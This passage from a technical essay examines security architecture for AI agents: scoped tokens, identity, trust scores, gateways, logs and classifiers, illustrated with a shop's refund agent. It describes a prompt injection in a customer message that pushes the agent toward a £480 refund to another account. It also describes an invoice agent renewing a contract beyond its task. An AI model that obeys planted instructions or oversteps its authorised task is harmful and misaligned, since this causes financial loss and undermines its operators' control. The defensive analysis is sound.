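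A fixed ceiling makes an agent somewhat less convenient to use. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 published add-ons, their system interrupted it 170 times. A good enough record could eventually have removed 145 of those interruptions. The other 25, about one for every two add-ons, involved actions that stay restricted however good the record is. That seems tolerable in a small test, but the tradeoff would be different for an agent whose main job is deploying software.

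The two positions are fairly close, since the Cloud Security Alliance requires a risk committee to approve promotion to the top level, and Zhang and Zhang allow a person to replace the ceiling with a new grant. Zhang and Zhang's objection is strongest against ladders on which software promotes an agent without a person's approval. They leave each organisation to decide where to set the ceiling, which is the harder problem. A manager asked to raise it will naturally look at the agent's record, which has the weaknesses described above. It is safer to start from the largest loss the company could bear, because that figure does not depend on how reliable the agent seems.

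## How the components depend on one another

A £1,000 payment limit protects the company only if a system outside the agent blocks larger payments. Most of the safeguards in this architecture depend on one another in this way, so a company that installs only one may gain little.

### What each component needs

Delegation needs tokens whose permissions can only be narrowed. An orchestrator can tell a subagent to refund at most £30, but a misled subagent may refund more unless its token has the same limit. The gateway must also determine which of two permissions is narrower, and Subramanian and Sengupta note that this depends on the domain. Any program can calculate that £30 is less than £50, but only the shop can decide whether permission to give refunds includes permission to give "goodwill credit".

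Tokens need to be bound to an identity. A token that works for whoever presents it still limits what that holder can do, but the company can't reject it when a thief presents it or cancel every token a compromised agent holds. *AgentKernel* (2026) reports that most agent frameworks accept a self-declared name or an API key as an identity, which allows impersonation and unauthorised delegation. Weak identity also makes agents less useful, because organisations that cannot verify a chain of delegation fall back on manual approval.

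Verifying an agent's identity doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* mentions an agent at Meta that passed every identity check in March 2026 and still exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees.

A trust model needs an identifier that lasts as long as the agent's history and a log that the agent can't write to. It must also change the tokens, as AgentCap's does, because otherwise an agent whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 can still do everything it could before.

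Revoking an agent's tokens may not stop its current work. OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), treats stopping work and revoking authority as separate operations because ending a task might leave a token valid at another service.

All of these components need mediation, because an agent that can reach the payment service by another route can ignore its token, and its actions there won't be logged. A classifier also needs a checkpoint that can hold an action until the classifier has judged it. The classifier judges only actions that the fixed limits allow, so those limits determine how much harm its mistakes can do.

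### A refund agent from first task to model update

In this example with invented figures, an online shop runs an agent that sends 30 refunds each working day. The manager has set a starting limit of £50 per refund and a ceiling of £100 that good performance cannot raise. People handle any refund above the current limit.

A support worker asks the agent to settle a complaint about a broken £42 kettle, and to give a refund only if the shop has no replacement in stock. The shop has registered the agent under a lasting identifier, and this run gets a temporary one. A policy service issues a token, valid for ten minutes, that allows one refund of up to £42 on this order, payable only to the card used to buy the kettle.

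The agent acts as an orchestrator and divides the job among subagents. One reads the customer's messages and photos using a read-only token. Another will send the money using a five-minute child token for the same order, amount and card.

One of the messages contains a planted instruction to refund £480 to a different account. The subagent that reads it has no permission to pay, but its report misleads the orchestrator, which tells the payment subagent to send £480. The gateway refuses the request because the amount and account don't match the token, and the log records the refusal.

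The orchestrator then tries to refund £42 to the correct card without checking the stock. The token allows this because it contains no condition about replacements. An action classifier that reads the worker's request and the agent's earlier tool calls could detect the missing stock check and block the refund.

After 20 working days, the agent has sent 600 refunds of up to £50. The shop audits all of them against its warehouse records and finds no errors. If the refunds were independent, the true error rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The manager raises the limit to £100, and the policy service applies the new limit to the next token it issues. If the same error rate held for larger refunds, the expected loss would be at most £15 a day, up from £7.50.

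Three weeks later, the model provider replaces the model. Each log entry includes the model version, so the shop can tell that its evidence comes from the old one. The manager returns the limit to £50, which the shop had accepted before the agent had a track record. Before raising it again, the shop wants 300 audited refunds from the new model without an error, which would take ten working days and indicate an error rate below about 1%.

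The policy service must also cancel any token it issued under the higher limit. The £100 ceiling and the restriction to the customer's own card stay in force throughout.

### Taking away one component at a time

Suppose the shop removes each component in turn and leaves the others in place:

| Removed | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | One model reads the customer's messages and holds the payment token | The gateway still refuses the £480 refund |
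| Narrowing tokens | The payment subagent holds the agent's full refund permission, so the £480 refund may go through | The log records the refund, and the classifier may block it |
| Durable identity | The shop can't attach 600 refunds to one agent or cancel all that agent's tokens | Each token still limits the amount, the card and the time |
| Trust model | The limit stays at £50 until a person changes it, even after a run of errors | All the other controls |
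| Log | The manager has no sound basis for the promotion, and nobody can trace a bad refund | The gateway still enforces every token |
| Mediation | The agent can pay by a route that ignores tokens and leaves no entry in the log | Only limits that the payment service enforces itself |
| Classifier | The £42 refund goes out without a stock check | The gateway still limits the amount and the card |

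Removing mediation does the most damage because it weakens every other control. The shop could most easily manage without a trust model, since a fixed £50 limit is safe, though sometimes inconvenient.

Researchers have tested real systems by removing parts, though smaller parts than these. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a system with two main protections. A gateway gives the agent a reference number and a short summary in place of sensitive data. When the agent proposes an external action, a separate program called the executor carries it out only if the action exactly matches the request that the policy approved.

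In 24 attacked cases, the full system leaked no secrets through messages between agents or shared memory. Without the reference numbers, secrets appeared in messages in five cases and in shared memory in two. Removing the executor caused no leaks of either kind, but the executor protects against forged, altered or replayed requests. In a separate test, it refused all 25 such requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. The samples are small, but the results support the claim that neither protection can replace the other.

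A component can also matter more for useful work than for safety. *ToolFence* (2026) found that its system's security came from checking the arguments of each call. The system completed more tasks mainly because a reviewer could grant permissions that the original rules had omitted, while two other parts only saved time.

Some layers may be nearly redundant. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested a four-layer design against four guarantees, with 20 runs for each combination of layers. Removing any one of three layers broke a guarantee in all 20 runs, but removing the remaining layer did so in only one, because another layer usually made the same decisions. The design's layers don't correspond exactly to the components in the table.

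The choice of test cases affects such results. *OpenAgenet* (2026) removed three checks from its system, including one on agents' registration credentials, and each time the system accepted the invalid case designed to test the missing check. This shows that the checks work, but not how often the success of a real attack would depend on them.

### Failures that several components share

Even a complete set of components can fail if they all rely on the same faulty service, rule or label. In the refund example, one policy service sets the limits, issues the tokens and cancels them. An attacker who took it over could issue a valid token for £10,000. The gateway would accept the signature, and the log would record an authorised refund.

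Silverlock calls shared control software of this kind a common dependency that must fail closed, meaning actions stop when it is unavailable. Failing closed keeps an outage from removing the limits, although the shop can't send refunds until the service returns. It doesn't help against a takeover, because the attacker can keep the service running. Ma and Schmid also trust their policy engine, and say SecureClaw cannot survive a compromise of its gateway or executor.

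A limit under separate control would help. If the shop's payment provider refused every refund above £100, and the policy service could not change that setting, the £10,000 token could not be used to issue a larger refund. OpenAI likewise advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment systems enforcing their own thresholds.

**Over-broad policy.** Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds to any card on a customer's account. An attacker breaks into an account, adds a card and requests a refund to it for an old order. The policy service issues a valid token, the subagent's token is no wider than its parent, and the log records a success. The agent's trust score may rise. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap's policy checker and audit log cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much.

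Ma and Schmid found the same weakness in their results. Only 4 of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and all four used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose the target, and the fourth applied a permitted action to the wrong object. More precise policies could stop such attacks.

An agent can also take a wrong action when nobody has attacked it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The policy may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing it means entering a contract, which was not part of the agent's task. OpenAI recommends limiting authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. These measures should work when somebody has foreseen that a payment can create a commitment.

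Better permissions can't correct false information. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the shop's records may wrongly show that a customer has returned a toaster. The agent then refunds the correct price to the correct card, as its instructions require. The shop would discover the mistake only by counting its stock or examining the parcel.

False labels can corrupt the trust model in a similar way. Suppose the shop counts a refund as good if the customer doesn't complain. Customers rarely complain about receiving money they aren't owed, but they often complain when the agent rightly refuses a claim. If 18 of the 600 refunds were wrong and nobody complained, the record would contain no errors and suggest an error rate below 0.5%, when the true rate was 3%, and the manager would promote the agent. An agent that refused those 18 claims might attract complaints and lose permissions.

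Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat outcome labels as security-critical configuration, like the policy. This seems right because anyone who controls the labels can indirectly change an agent's permissions. The shop should base its labels on audits of the goods and use complaints only as a reason to investigate.

### What the full design costs

Policy checks add little delay. Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds for a local check, compared with 500 to 2,000 for a response from a language model. Lower task completion is a bigger drawback of the restrictions. With SecureClaw, GPT-4o mini completed 60.8% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 70.1% without it.

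Suggesting a safe alternative after a refusal, such as saving a draft for approval, can recover some useful work. When Ma and Schmid had SecureClaw do this on a sample of 50 attacked tasks from the ASB benchmark, it raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

The largest burden may be the time people spend overseeing agents. In *The State of the Agent*, a survey report from the security company Rubrik's research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, 81% of respondents said auditing and monitoring agents by hand took more time than the agents were meant to save. Rubrik has a commercial interest in this finding, and the figure records opinions rather than measured hours.

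The refund agent illustrates when a trust model is worth the effort. Suppose the shop gets five requests a day for refunds between £50 and £100, and a person needs four minutes for each. Promoting the agent saves 20 minutes a day. Auditing 300 refunds after a model update, at two minutes each, takes ten hours. The shop would need 30 working days to recover that time, so if the provider updates the model every month, the shop loses time overall. With 50 such requests a day, it would recover the ten hours in three days.

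A small shop might therefore do better with a fixed limit of £50 per refund and no trust model. If the gateway also limited the agent to 30 refunds a day, the shop would lose at most £1,500 a day, even if every refund were fraudulent.

### What to build first

A component is of little use before the ones it depends on, which suggests this order:

1. List every agent, its owner and the systems it can reach.
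2. Give one agent its own short-lived credentials, send its tool calls and network connections through checkpoints, and start the log.
3. Narrow its tokens and set a ceiling on the loss it can cause.
4. Let it delegate to subagents.
5. Add a trust model if there is enough work to justify one.

The first step is also the first item on OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs. Silverlock recommends starting with one agent that has a limited job but handles important records, making the changes in the second step, and then using the log to decide which permissions the agent needs. A company can add a classifier as soon as it has a checkpoint, and some agent products already include one.

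A company that follows this order may leave permissions broad while it studies the log and then never narrow them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who says that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." The shop should therefore impose the £50 limit on the first day, even if it needs a month of records to decide which databases the agent should read.

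Partial adoption doesn't require a new platform. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built the same checks both as one central system and as a gateway in front of services with access lists. Both versions blocked all 18 simulated violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. The central system added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy. Liu designed both systems and the test cases, but the result suggests that a company can add the checks to services it already runs.

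Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals and found that they most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). Existing login systems and network filters can provide part of the second step, but a filter that can't read a payment's amount can't enforce the £50 limit.

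### Guidance and current practice

OpenAI's guide recommends most of this architecture. It calls for agent identities separate from employees' accounts, short-lived credentials for each task, enforcement at the affected system, and records that link each action to the person who requested it. It allows review by another model but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

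Before a company gives an agent more access, OpenAI's guide recommends documenting how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The guide's checklist also calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. The checklist doesn't include a change of model, so it wouldn't cover the update in the refund example. The guide has no numerical trust score and reports no results from companies that have followed it.

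One survey suggests that many organisations have given agents authority before building these controls. Zorz reports that 70% of respondents let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, while 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Illumio published the survey, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

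The organisations in the 70% figure may still require human approval for some decisions. The two percentages may also describe different organisations. If both cover the full sample, between 21% and 51% of respondents had handed over such decisions without being able to audit every action.

Respondents were more confident when the question was broader: 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems. Although 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between a company's systems, so these findings support the case for buying its product.

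A smaller survey found a similar gap. Cequence, another security company, commissioned Enterprise Management Associates to question 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. According to TechInformed, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% said new agents received only the access their task required. Only 34% checked authorization when an agent attempted an action, and 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents.

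Ownership is often unclear too. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had a defined owner. An organisation needs both an inventory and a check on each action before it is ready for a trust model. Otherwise, the model would have incomplete evidence and no reliable way to enforce a demotion.
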